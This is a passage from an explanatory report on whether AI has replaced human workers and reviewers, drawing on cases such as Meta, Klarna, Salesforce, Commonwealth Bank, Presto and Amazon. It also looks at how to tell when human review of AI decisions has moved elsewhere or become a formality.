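The published extracts of Protti's memo contain no error rates, and "accurate" could mean several things. An automated system might follow Meta's written rules more often, treat similar projects more consistently, or miss fewer features that later cause harm. Only missing fewer harmful features would show that it was a better reviewer, because a system could do well on the other two measures and still overlook a danger that the rules don't cover.

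Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* doubts that AI was responsible at all. Protti wrote of a "consistent and automated process", which could mean ordinary software, and Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s before cutting staff and hiring again. That reading is reasonable from the memo alone, but NPR's documents describe an AI-driven decision at the centre of the new process, which was spreading through the company in April and May. The order of events fits replacement by AI better than a cut made in anticipation of it, although over-hiring may also explain some of the dismissals.

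Human review stopped being the default in the spring, before any jobs were cut. The October cut mainly made it harder to restore human review as the default.

At Meta, AI has mostly taken over checking people's work. Employees design the features and are responsible for them, so the cut shows how far Meta trusts AI as a checker. The more that agents also write the features, answer the questionnaire or confirm that the requirements have been met, the stronger the evidence that they work unsupervised.

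#### The order behind the reviews

Meta must keep doing these reviews. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, that it had broken a 2012 privacy settlement. The new order requires a privacy review of every new or modified product before release, and independent audits will continue every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance. The FTC's public summary of the order does not specify that a person must conduct each review, so Meta may have room to automate them. Its European operations may change less, because decisions about products and data there stay with its headquarters in Ireland, according to NPR.

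The independent assessments are the most likely place for a decline in review to show up, but they need to be compared fairly with what came before. In May 2023, two years before the automation, the FTC said that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme. The standard set by Meta's employees was therefore not very high, and a new failure would not prove that AI had caused it. The public evidence that results have improved is still only Protti's claim, and the evidence that they have worsened is mostly the fears of current and former staff.

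### When the thing checked is the AI itself

Raters and annotators score a model's answers, correct them or write better ones, and the developer uses the results to train and test the model. Two job cuts among these workers in 2025 seem at first to be the clearest examples of removing people who check AI.

WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products, including the chatbot Gemini. Internal documents seen by WIRED indicated that GlobalLogic was using human raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. If that system replaced the workers who were laid off, an AI now does the evaluation they did. Some workers gave a different explanation for the layoffs, saying the company was retaliating against them for complaining about pay and conditions.

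The same month, Elon Musk's AI company xAI dismissed about 500 of the roughly 1,500 people who labelled data and taught its Grok chatbot, according to Business Insider. Most of those dismissed were generalists. xAI said it would expand its team of specialist tutors, in fields such as science and finance, tenfold. If it did, people still checked Grok's answers, but more of them were specialists. A count of job losses alone would include the 500 dismissals but not the new specialist jobs.

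Raters also have less power over an AI's work than a refund clerk does. They judge a small selection of answers, often to improve a later version of the model, and cannot stop an answer before a user reads it. Gemini and Grok were already replying to millions of people without human approval before any raters were cut. Losing raters can make a model's faults harder to find and slower to correct, but it doesn't remove an approval step.

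## Tracing where the work went: customer support

Most customer support staff are producers, so when a company announces that an AI agent has replaced them, outsiders can ask what happened to the work. Customers still have cracked kettles and missing parcels after a layoff, and either people or software must handle these problems or they go unresolved.

### Balancing the contacts

A contact here means one customer problem, however many messages it takes. If demand stays the same, the number of contacts before a job cut must equal the number the AI agent solves afterwards, plus those the remaining staff handle, those outside contractors handle, and those that go unserved.

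Suppose a retailer has 100 support staff who handle 100,000 contacts a month, or 1,000 each. It brings in an AI agent and cuts 80 of the staff. The agent closes 60,000 contacts a month, but 10,000 of those customers come back with the same problem, so it solves only 50,000. The other 50,000 problems need a person. The 20 remaining staff take 20,000 of them and a contractor takes 15,000. The last 15,000 customers wait, give up or never get through.

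| Where the problem ends up | Contacts a month | Lost posts this explains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent solves it | 50,000 | 50 |
| The remaining staff handle it | 20,000 | 0 |
| A contractor handles it | 15,000 | 15 |
| Nobody does | 15,000 | 15 |
| Total | 100,000 | 80 |

The retailer could announce that its agent closes 60 percent of contacts and has replaced 80 people. The first claim is true, but the agent accounts for only 50 of the 80 jobs. Relocation accounts for 15 and worse service for the other 15.

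The starting number can mislead, because demand rarely stays the same. If the retailer stops selling a faulty kettle that caused 10,000 contacts a month, ten posts become unnecessary with or without an agent. Customers may also take their questions elsewhere. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March, and found they were about three times more likely to have used an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, than the company's own chatbot in their latest service interaction. A company whose contacts fall may therefore credit its own agent with work that another company's AI did.

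Contacts also differ in difficulty, and companies tend to give AI agents the easy ones first. Suppose half of the retailer's contacts take a person five minutes and the other half take 15. That is a million minutes of work a month, or about 167 hours for each of the 100 staff. An AI agent that resolves all the easy contacts handles 50 percent of the contacts but only 25 percent of the work, so it explains the loss of 25 jobs rather than 50. Hours are therefore a better measure than contacts, but few companies publish them.

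An agent can also account for more job cuts than you would estimate from the contacts it handles itself. If it drafts replies and looks up orders for the remaining 20 staff, they might handle 30,000 contacts a month instead of 20,000. The extra 10,000 would count as the staff's work, although the agent made them possible.

### Closed chats and solved problems

Companies usually publish the resolution rate, the share of customer contacts that an agent closes without handing them to a person. This rate can change a great deal with the choice of denominator. If the retailer sends 75,000 of its 100,000 contacts to the agent, which closes 60,000, the agent has closed 80 percent of the contacts it received and 60 percent of all contacts, and it has solved 50 percent. The retailer could put any of these three figures in a press release.

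A chat can close because the customer got an answer, or because the customer stopped typing, lost patience or followed a link to a page that didn't answer the question. For example, the agent promises the customer with the cracked kettle a refund within five days and closes the chat. The money doesn't arrive, and the customer phones on the eighth day. If the shop looks for repeat contacts only in its chat system, or only within a week, it will record the chat as solved and the call as a new contact.

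Repeat contacts are therefore a useful check on the resolution rate, provided the company counts them across every channel and over a long enough period. They should also be compared with the rate before the agent was introduced, since some customers came back after talking to a person too. If 10 percent of the retailer's customers had to get in touch again when people did the work, the agent's rate of one in six, or about 17 percent, is worse, but only by about 7 percentage points.

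Some companies instead ask customers whether their issue was resolved. Klarna does this in surveys after phone calls and chats, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. This is better than counting closed chats, but only some customers answer surveys, and a customer who answers yes after the agent promises a refund may never receive it.

Neither method catches a wrong answer that the customer believes. If the agent wrongly says that the kettle is out of warranty and the customer accepts this, the chat closes, the customer doesn't call back and the survey score may even be good. To find an escaped error like this, meaning a mistake that takes effect because no check caught it, a reviewer has to read a sample of closed chats.

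### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna made the best-known claim of this kind in February 2024, a month after launching an AI assistant built with OpenAI's technology. Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time staff. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent, and that the typical time to resolve a request had dropped from 11 minutes to under two. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

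The fall in repeat inquiries is the most valuable of these figures because it suggests that the assistant wasn't just closing chats. The 700 is harder to interpret. If 700 people shared 2.3 million conversations a month, each would handle about 3,300, or roughly 155 every working day. That leaves about three minutes per conversation, much less than 11. The numbers could still be consistent if Klarna's human staff ran several chats at once, or if Klarna gave less weight to very short conversations, but they don't show how Klarna arrived at 700. The "two-thirds" figure also counts only chats, so it leaves out phone calls.

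#### Whose jobs?

Many readers compare the 700 with Klarna's falling headcount. According to Banking Dive, the company had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, and its share prospectus attributed the decline to a strategic decision to cut headcount and use AI. By the end of 2025 it had 2,795 employees and 354 consultants.

But Klarna outsources its customer service. Its annual report describes the people who do this work as "not part of Klarna's workforce". When the assistant takes over a chat, the person who loses work is probably on a contractor's payroll, and the 2,795 employees mostly did other work. And the first 1,175 of the lost jobs went in 2023, before the assistant existed. Klarna's headcount is therefore poor evidence about who answers its customers.

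The annual report describes site visits, weekly meetings with the contractors' managers and anonymous surveys of their staff, but it doesn't give the number of these workers. Sumability's *Klarna's AI Assistant Handles 2.3M Customer Chats, Cutting Work of 700 Employees*, a weak source that briefly summarizes the 2024 announcement, reports that Klarna expected its customer service staff to fall from 3,000 to 2,300. If that is right, Klarna still expected 2,300 people to answer customers while the assistant did the work of 700.

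#### What the costs show

Costs are a better guide than headcount because they include what Klarna pays contractors. Fintech Takes, a newsletter about financial technology, found in the prospectus that spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The 2024 fall of $37 million is close to the $40 million Klarna had predicted. But costs fell by $47 million in 2023 without the assistant, so Klarna might have saved much of the $37 million anyway.

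In November 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). That is 22 percent more work than the original claim. The value of purchases made through Klarna grew by about 20 percent in 2025 alone, adjusted for currency changes and the sale of a business, so the assistant may have been doing a similar share of a larger workload.

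By then Klarna had also changed course. According to Contrary Research, Siemiatkowski acknowledged in May 2025 that the company had gone "too far" in automating customer service and said it would hire people for that work again. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a plan in which AI answers the easy questions and people provide a "VIP" service. Klarna would recruit some of these people from its own customers, and they would log in when demand is high. Klarna's employee headcount still fell by 627 in 2025, but that count may not include people who work on demand.

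The savings seem to have levelled off since. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports customer service and operations costs of $57 million, up 18 percent from $48 million a year earlier, excluding share-based pay and a few other items. Purchases also grew 18 percent, so Klarna spent between 15 and 16 cents on this work for every $100 of purchases in both quarters. But a single quarter can mislead. Over the first half of 2026, costs including those items rose only about 10 percent, to $112 million, while revenue grew 35 percent.

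Most likely, the assistant replaced a good deal of human work in 2024, mostly at contractors, and Klarna then found a limit to how much it could replace and put some people back. Its return to hiring doesn't mean that the original claim was false, because an assistant can do the work of 700 people even if a company wrongly decides that it can do the work of 1,000.

### Salesforce

Salesforce sells business software, including Agentforce, the AI agent system it uses for its own customer support. In a podcast interview that drew wide attention in September 2025, chief executive Marc Benioff said he had cut support from 9,000 people to about 5,000 "because I need less heads" (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). The claim also advertises Agentforce, so it deserves more checking than usual.

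Benioff gave enough numbers to try to estimate where the work went. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that Agentforce had held about 1.5 million conversations with customers, and that people had held about the same number over the same period. VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025) quotes him as saying that "those same interactions are still happening today", half of them with AI. If people used to handle all the conversations and now handle half, the company needs about 4,500 fewer support staff, which is close to the 4,000 he cut.

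That calculation assumes that Agentforce solves every problem it receives. In an account of how it moved support engineers to other jobs, Salesforce gives the agent's resolution rate as 63 percent. At that rate, Agentforce would have resolved about 945,000 of its 1.5 million conversations and left 555,000 unresolved. If all of those customers then went to a person, the human total already includes them, and there were about 2.4 million separate problems. Agentforce would have solved 39 percent of them, which would explain about 3,500 of the original 9,000 jobs.

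Even 3,500 is probably too high, because the conversations people handle likely take more work than those the AI agent handles. Agentforce went live on Salesforce's help site at the start of 2025. Over about eight months, people handled 1.5 million conversations, which is one or two per working day for each of 5,000 to 9,000 people. A support engineer may spend hours on a fault in a customer's software. The AI agent may get many quick questions, including some that customers would once have answered by searching the site themselves, without taking up an engineer's time.

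Salesforce's statement also differs slightly from Benioff's. The company told reporters that the number of support cases had declined and that it no longer needed to "actively backfill" support engineer roles, according to KTVU's *Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO Marc Benioff says*. "Cases" could mean only problems that reach a person. If it means all problems, demand fell, and that part of the drop in staff workload shouldn't be attributed to the agent.

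#### Where the 4,000 went

Many news reports described the change as 4,000 layoffs, but Salesforce said it had moved "hundreds" of employees into professional services, sales and customer success, and left other posts empty when people resigned. Benioff had earlier said that about half of the 9,000 support agents could take other roles, such as finding new sales prospects, according to Martin's *Half of Salesforce's 9,000 Customer Support Agents Could be "Redeployed"*.

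"Hundreds" is presumably fewer than 1,000, so more than 3,000 posts need another explanation. Resignations probably don't account for them all. At Klarna, 22 percent of employees left during 2025. At that rate, a support department of 9,000 would lose about 2,000 people in a year, leaving 1,000 or more posts unexplained. Turnover in support may be higher than Klarna's overall rate, Benioff may have rounded generously, or Salesforce may have dismissed some of the staff. KTVU had reported in February 2025 that the company would cut 1,000 jobs while hiring for AI roles, but not how many of the cuts were in support.

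A company can also undo the change more easily if it moves support engineers to other jobs instead of dismissing them. An engineer who now handles contract renewals still knows the product and could return to support within weeks if the AI agent failed.

The gaps in the two companies' accounts are in different places.

| | Klarna | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's share of the work | Two-thirds of chats in early 2024 | Half of conversations in 2025 |
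| Customers who come back | 25 percent fewer than before, but no underlying rate | No figure |
| Remaining support staff | No figure | About 5,000 |
| Contractors | Provide customer service, but no headcount | No figure |
| Customers who go unserved | No figure | No figure |
| Where the former staff went | No figure | "Hundreds" moved to other jobs; no breakdown of the rest |

Both companies publish how much work the agent handles, but not how many customers gave up or how many of the agent's answers a human reviewer reads. The staff who handle Salesforce's other 1.5 million conversations are answering different customers or taking over conversations the agent failed to resolve. They see its mistakes only when a customer notices one and asks for help.

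### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. It reversed the decision the following month. The cut was much smaller than Salesforce's, but the dispute made public information that companies normally keep private.

The bank had said that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Even if that was right, it was a weak case for cutting 45 jobs, because it comes to only about nine calls per working day for each job. Someone who takes a call every ten minutes for seven hours answers about 42 a day, so 2,000 calls a week would occupy roughly ten people.

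Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes managers offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, for refusing to share call figures. According to the union, management then admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

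The bank's own explanation was vaguer. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles "were not redundant". The bank apologised to the 45 employees, who could keep their jobs or leave with a payment. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) reports that the original plan was to cut 90 jobs, of which these 45 were in direct banking.

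The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. A bot can take 2,000 calls a week while other causes add 3,000, leaving staff with 1,000 more than before. The bank mistakenly assumed that its staff would receive one fewer call for every call the bot answered.

Team leaders usually listen to calls and correct mistakes, and they have less time for this when they also answer phones. A support cut that removes only producers can therefore reduce review if team leaders take over their calls.

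The reversal is strong evidence that the bot could not do the work of those 45 people in mid-2025, but voice agents improved rapidly over the following year, so it is almost no evidence about what one could do in December 2026. It also doesn't mean that people began to check what the bot told callers, since the employees who stayed had been answering their own calls. Reversals are also a poor measure of how often such cuts fail. This one happened because a union had members in the call centre and could go to a tribunal, whereas a company with no union might have let the queue grow.

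### Surveys of support staffing and rehiring

The most detailed recent survey evidence comes from Gartner, which questioned 321 customer service and support leaders in September and October 2025. Gartner has published the results in several instalments, with headline figures ranging from 20 percent to more than 80 percent depending on what it counted.

| What the leaders reported | Share |
|---|---|
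| They have reduced support staffing because of AI | 20% |
| Staffing is stable while they handle more customers | 55% |
| They have made, or plan, frontline layoffs in response to AI by early 2027 | 31% |
| They are reducing frontline headcount gradually as people leave | 63% |
| They expect to reduce headcount within 18 months, by any method | Over 80% |

Gartner (2025) published the first two figures in early December, under a headline stressing that "only" 20 percent had cut staff. Two weeks later, Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025) reported the expectations of over 80 percent. In April, Gartner (2026) published the figures for layoffs and gradual reductions. All of these figures describe the same 321 people, so a newspaper could use them to report either that AI has hardly touched support jobs or that it is about to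 shrink nearly every department.

The 20 and 63 percent figures are the hardest to reconcile. Managers may not think of leaving posts empty after resignations as having "reduced staffing due to AI", or they may have included reductions that had only just begun. Gartner's press releases paraphrase the questions, so either explanation is possible. The figures are also shares of leaders, not jobs, so a company that cut 4,000 support posts would have the same weight as one that cut four.

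The change measured by the 55 percent figure would not appear in any layoff count. If a department handles 20 percent more customers with the same staff, AI may be doing work that the department would otherwise have hired people to do.

Gartner also found that 42 percent of organisations were hiring for specialist posts such as automation analysts and designers of AI conversations, and that 58 percent of leaders planned to train support staff as knowledge management specialists, who would review and curate AI-generated content. Some support staff may therefore be moving from answering customers to reviewing, although checking the articles an agent relies on differs from checking what it tells a customer.

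Gartner's figures on rehiring are forecasts, though people often repeat them as findings. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon the plan. In a March 2025 poll of 163 service leaders, it found that 95 percent planned to keep human staff, but the retailer that kept only 20 of 100 people could also have given that answer. In February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles.

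Gartner reasoned that AI was not yet mature enough to replace human expertise and judgement. That was a fair reading of Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank in 2025, but agents have become much more capable since Gartner's survey, so Gartner could be wrong about how many companies need people back.

### Checking again at 3, 12 and 24 months

Checking a company's claim about customer support job cuts only once tends to favour the company, because it chooses when to announce the cuts and the harm from bad service appears later. It is better to check the same claim several times.

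After three months, the main thing to look for is strain on the remaining staff. Longer waiting times, more overtime, shorter opening hours, supervisors on the phones and adverts for temporary staff all suggest that the agent is doing less than the company expected. The Commonwealth Bank's plan failed this test within weeks. People working out a notice period may still be answering customers, so it also helps to confirm that they have left. A lack of strain is only mild evidence that the agent has replaced the staff, because those who remain can work unusually hard for three months, and a team cut in January may not face a busy season until December.

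By 12 months, outsiders can compare the same month in both years, which removes most seasonal effects. Many companies will also have published a full year of costs. If spending on employees has fallen but spending on outside services has risen by nearly as much, the work has probably moved. Job adverts should by now show whether the company is hiring for the old tasks, even under new job titles. This is also a good time to ask for figures on repeat contacts across all channels and on the share of customers who abandon a call or chat, which a company has good reason to publish if they are favourable.

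A year may not be enough to judge a company's claims. Twelve months after the launch, Klarna's customer service costs had fallen and its claims looked sound, but about three months later Siemiatkowski admitted that automation had gone too far.

At 24 months, slower damage should be visible, such as customers not renewing or more complaints to an ombudsman. The agent will also have changed. A company that rehired people after a year may have replaced them again with a better model, and one whose agent once took only simple questions may now let it settle disputes. Whether a judgement is about the original cut or the company today, it should be based on the agent running at that time. For Salesforce, 24 months after Benioff's interview is September 2027.

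It helps to ask for the same measure in the same words each time. Martin reports an early claim that Agentforce resolved 85 percent of queries without human help, but Salesforce later put the figure at 63 percent. The agent may have begun to take harder questions, or Salesforce may have changed what it counts as resolved. Only a change in counting would leave customers no worse off than before.

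## Finding out whether the human check has gone, moved or become a formality

When a company cuts its reviewers, someone else may still do their checking, perhaps at a contractor in another country, though from outside the agent can appear to work alone. Reviewers who keep their jobs may approve nearly everything without looking, which outsiders can mistake for careful supervision.

### Checks that moved out of sight

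Presto Automation, the restaurant-technology company that the SEC acted against in January 2025, sold Presto Voice, which took spoken orders at drive-throughs. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), people entered every order in the original version of Presto's own technology. The software turned the customer's speech into text, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India entered the order from that text, and the software read a confirmation back. In June 2023 Presto began testing a more advanced version at a few restaurants, where people still entered about 70 percent of orders until at least December.

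Presto told investors that over 95 percent of orders needed no intervention, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. An order that a worker in the Philippines had entered in full therefore counted as needing none. In January 2023 one executive objected that Presto was advertising its accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto corrected its filings after it learned of the SEC's investigation. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* describes a change in its marketing too, from claiming that orders were taken without "any human intervention" to claiming that they were taken without help from restaurant staff. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid no civil penalty because it had cooperated and begun to correct the problems, according to the SEC's summary of the case (2025).

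Most of these hidden workers were producers, since they entered the orders themselves. Presto added in later filings that they also reviewed and corrected orders. A restaurant that dismissed its order-taker after installing the original version would have moved the job abroad, even if its managers believed they had automated it.

The 70 percent figure may also overstate how much help the newer software needed. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, a later chief executive, Lefevre, argued that the workers stepped in too often and so kept the AI from learning to handle unusual orders. How often people intervene depends partly on how many mistakes a company will tolerate. If Presto had cut these workers for Lefevre's reason, it would have been accepting more mistakes, and the AI might have been no better than before.

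#### The dispute over Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets customers leave a shop without paying at a till. It works out what each person took and sends a receipt afterwards. The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* repeats its earlier report that, as of mid-2022, Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system. Their jobs included labelling images and videos to train it and double-checking some transactions. According to Scientific American, an anonymous source put the number of human reviews as high as 700 per 1,000 transactions. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* gives Amazon's target as 20 to 50 per 1,000.

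The report got little attention until April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing the system from its US grocery shops. By then the story had changed in the retelling. The educational publisher McGraw Hill (2024), for example, described more than 1,000 remote "cashiers" ringing up many of the transactions.

Amazon disputed both the number of workers and the description of what they did. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave the fullest reply to Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. He said people had labelled a significant portion of early shopping trips in the large shops, but only to train the software, not while it was producing the receipt. He added that people checked a "very small percentage" of trips before the customer got a receipt, mainly those where the software's confidence was low. Kumar thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high, but would not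 give the real figure.

The two accounts may be closer than they seem. If the 700 included every trip that someone labelled, that figure could be roughly right even if people delayed only a few receipts to check them. Only those receipt checks count as review, because labellers, like the raters who scored Gemini's answers, can't stop a mistake before it reaches the customer. Without Amazon's figure, outsiders can't tell how common the checks were in 2022 or how common they are now.

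#### Traces that hidden reviewers leave

Contracts with outside firms can show whether the human check has moved. Many suppliers of business software publish lists of the subcontractors that handle customers' data, partly because European law requires them to tell business customers about changes. If an outsourcing firm appears on the list a month after a company lays off its reviewers, the checking has probably moved. Costs can also suggest this, because the total cost of a contractor who charges per case rises in proportion to the number of cases, while the total cost of software usually rises more slowly.

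Job adverts can also provide evidence of human review. Presto had to hire, train and supervise its order-takers, and a contractor doing similar work has to recruit. Its adverts may not name the client, but they often describe the task, such as validating automated decisions or handling exceptions, and list shifts that match the client's opening hours.

Response times can also show that people are still involved. McGraw Hill mentions Just Walk Out receipts that arrived hours late. If the refund shop answers simple requests in five seconds and awkward ones in about 20 minutes, with almost nothing in between, a person is probably handling the awkward ones. This is more likely still if awkward requests sent at midnight get no answer until nine the next morning, or if delays grow on public holidays in the contractor's country. But a contractor with night shifts would leave no such pattern, and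 a shop may delay some payments on purpose while it runs an automated fraud check.

Most of these traces show only that people are involved somewhere. A contractor's advert for video labellers would look much the same whether the labellers were training a model or checking bills. It is therefore better to ask the company what share of cases a person sees before the decision takes effect, whoever employs that person.

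### Checks that exist only on paper

Even when a company does have reviewers, they may catch very little. A simple formula gives the share of all decisions that are wrong and get past the reviewer:

**escaped errors = e × (1 − s × d)**

Here e is the agent's error rate, s is the share of its work that someone reviews, and d is the share of errors in that reviewed work that the reviewer catches. Suppose the refund shop's agent prepares 1,000 refunds a day and gets 50 of them, or 5 percent, wrong, and a clerk reviews them all. If the clerk is careful and catches 60 percent of the errors, 20 wrong refunds get through. If the clerk approves almost automatically and catches only 10 percent, 45 get through.

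| Reviewer | Share reviewed (s) | Errors caught (d) | Escaped errors | Escaped errors if the reviewer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk | 100% | 60% | 2% | 5% |
| Inattentive clerk | 100% | 10% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Careful clerk who checks one in ten | 10% | 60% | 4.7% | 5% |

If the shop dismisses the careful clerk who reads everything, two and a half times as many errors escape, whereas dismissing the inattentive one raises escaped errors by only a ninth, which the shop might not notice. A manager could then announce that the agent has worked without human review for six months and nothing has gone wrong, even though the agent would still be making 50 mistakes a day.

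A small rise in errors after a cut is therefore ambiguous. The rise equals e × s × d, so if the clerk reviewed everything, a rise of half a percentage point could mean that the agent is wrong 5 percent of the time and the clerk caught a tenth of its mistakes, or that the agent is wrong 0.625 percent of the time and the clerk caught 80 percent. The agent is much better than it has to be to support the shop's announcement only in the second case. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to examine the refunds carefully and count the wrong ones.

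The formula assumes that the reviewed cases are typical. Amazon's reviewers mainly saw the trips the software was unsure about, and a shop could select refunds for review in the same way. If a clerk checks one case in ten and those cases contain half of the errors, catching 60 percent of those errors leaves an error rate of 3.5 percent instead of 4.7. The formula also leaves out correct decisions that reviewers overrule, and it counts a $10 mistake the same as a $1,000 one.

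#### How much reviewers catch

People who see a machine's answer before deciding tend to go along with it, which psychologists call automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct grade about 80 percent of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the correct grade only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent. If the shop's clerks caught wrong refunds at those rates, between 2.7 and 4 percent of all refunds would still be wrong after review.

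The radiologists looked at the images, but other reviewers may not look at the cases they sign off. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said it built the system to speed up payment for routine tests. The software matched diagnoses to treatments and was much simpler than an AI agent, but a doctor who signed a batch of an agent's decisions without reading them would provide no better a check.

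A high approval rate could come from inattentive reviewers or from a good agent. The shop can test its reviewers by planting mistakes. If it adds 100 refunds it knows are wrong and the clerk stops 12, the clerk is catching roughly one error in eight. Twenty planted refunds would be too few, because a clerk who stopped two of them might catch anywhere from 1 to 32 percent of errors. The shop would also need to keep the test secret, because most people check more carefully when they know someone is testing them.

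Time per case is a cruder measure, but outsiders can sometimes estimate it from the number of reviewers and the number of decisions. A very short time is strong evidence that the check is a formality, but a long time is weaker evidence that it is real, because a clerk can have the case open while doing something else.

### Reviewers whom the rules require

Some reviewers keep their jobs because a rule requires them, however good the software is. In breast screening, for example, many countries have two radiologists read each woman's X-rays separately because one might miss a cancer. Germany's national programme requires this, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a study of 463,094 women in that programme, screening with AI found 6.7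 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for more tests. That result would be a reason to consider using fewer readers, but a German clinic couldn't do that unless the rule changed.

Similarly, JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that prescribing laws assume that only a licensed human can prescribe. Utah therefore had to grant a temporary exemption before an AI could renew prescriptions there. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes such exemptions as agreements that adjust a rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period. The office can grant one only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees.

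A clinic that has no exemption from the rule requiring a doctor will keep its doctor however accurate its AI is, so the doctor's presence is almost no evidence of how well the AI works. It is also not good evidence of careful review. A rule that requires a signature may not set a minimum reading time, and a firm can keep one licensed reviewer while tripling the number of cases that person signs.

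Changes to the rules are more informative. If a regulator exempts a firm because of measured results and the firm then reduces its review, outsiders have an event to watch for and a reason to believe that the agent can work with less review. If the rule lapses and the firm cuts its reviewers the next week, it may have wanted to save their salaries all along.

### Evidence that can justify removing a reviewer

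#### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence of this kind comes from a Swedish trial in which AI replaced part of a human check. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, AI sorted the examinations into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

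Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI-supported group, compared with 73.8 percent in the control group. It correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detection did not come from raising more false alarms.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They are the closest medical equivalent of the refund shop's escaped errors. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not more than 20 percent worse. The results were compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, so AI support narrowly met that standard.

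It also reduced the reading work by 44 percent in the researchers' interim results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader. If the other 10 percent had two, that makes 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a saving of 45 percent, which is close to the measured figure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and standard reading found 5.1. The difference just missed statistical significance, and the analysis was evidence only that detection had not fallen. A hospital that wanted to know whether more cancers were being missed had to wait for the 2026 results.

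Even then, the trial supports removing the second radiologist from most examinations and keeping the first. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which reviews studies from 2015 to 2025, describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that came closer to testing AI without people. One radiologist working with AI found about 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found about 2 percent fewer than two radiologists, which was close enough to pass the trial's test. But the trial compared different readings of the same women's X-rays, so it shows more about what AI alone would have flagged than about what would happen if a clinic stopped using radiologists.

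The Swedish system read images and was not an AI agent, so its results don't transfer to an agent that pays refunds or audits accounts. But a refund department could use the same method by assigning cases at random and counting the mistakes found later.

#### Utah's acne prescriptions

Few companies will run a two-year trial before changing a process, and Utah's latest pilot shows a quicker approach. In October 2026 the state let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The one-year pilot covers only mild to moderate acne, and severe or complex cases go to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

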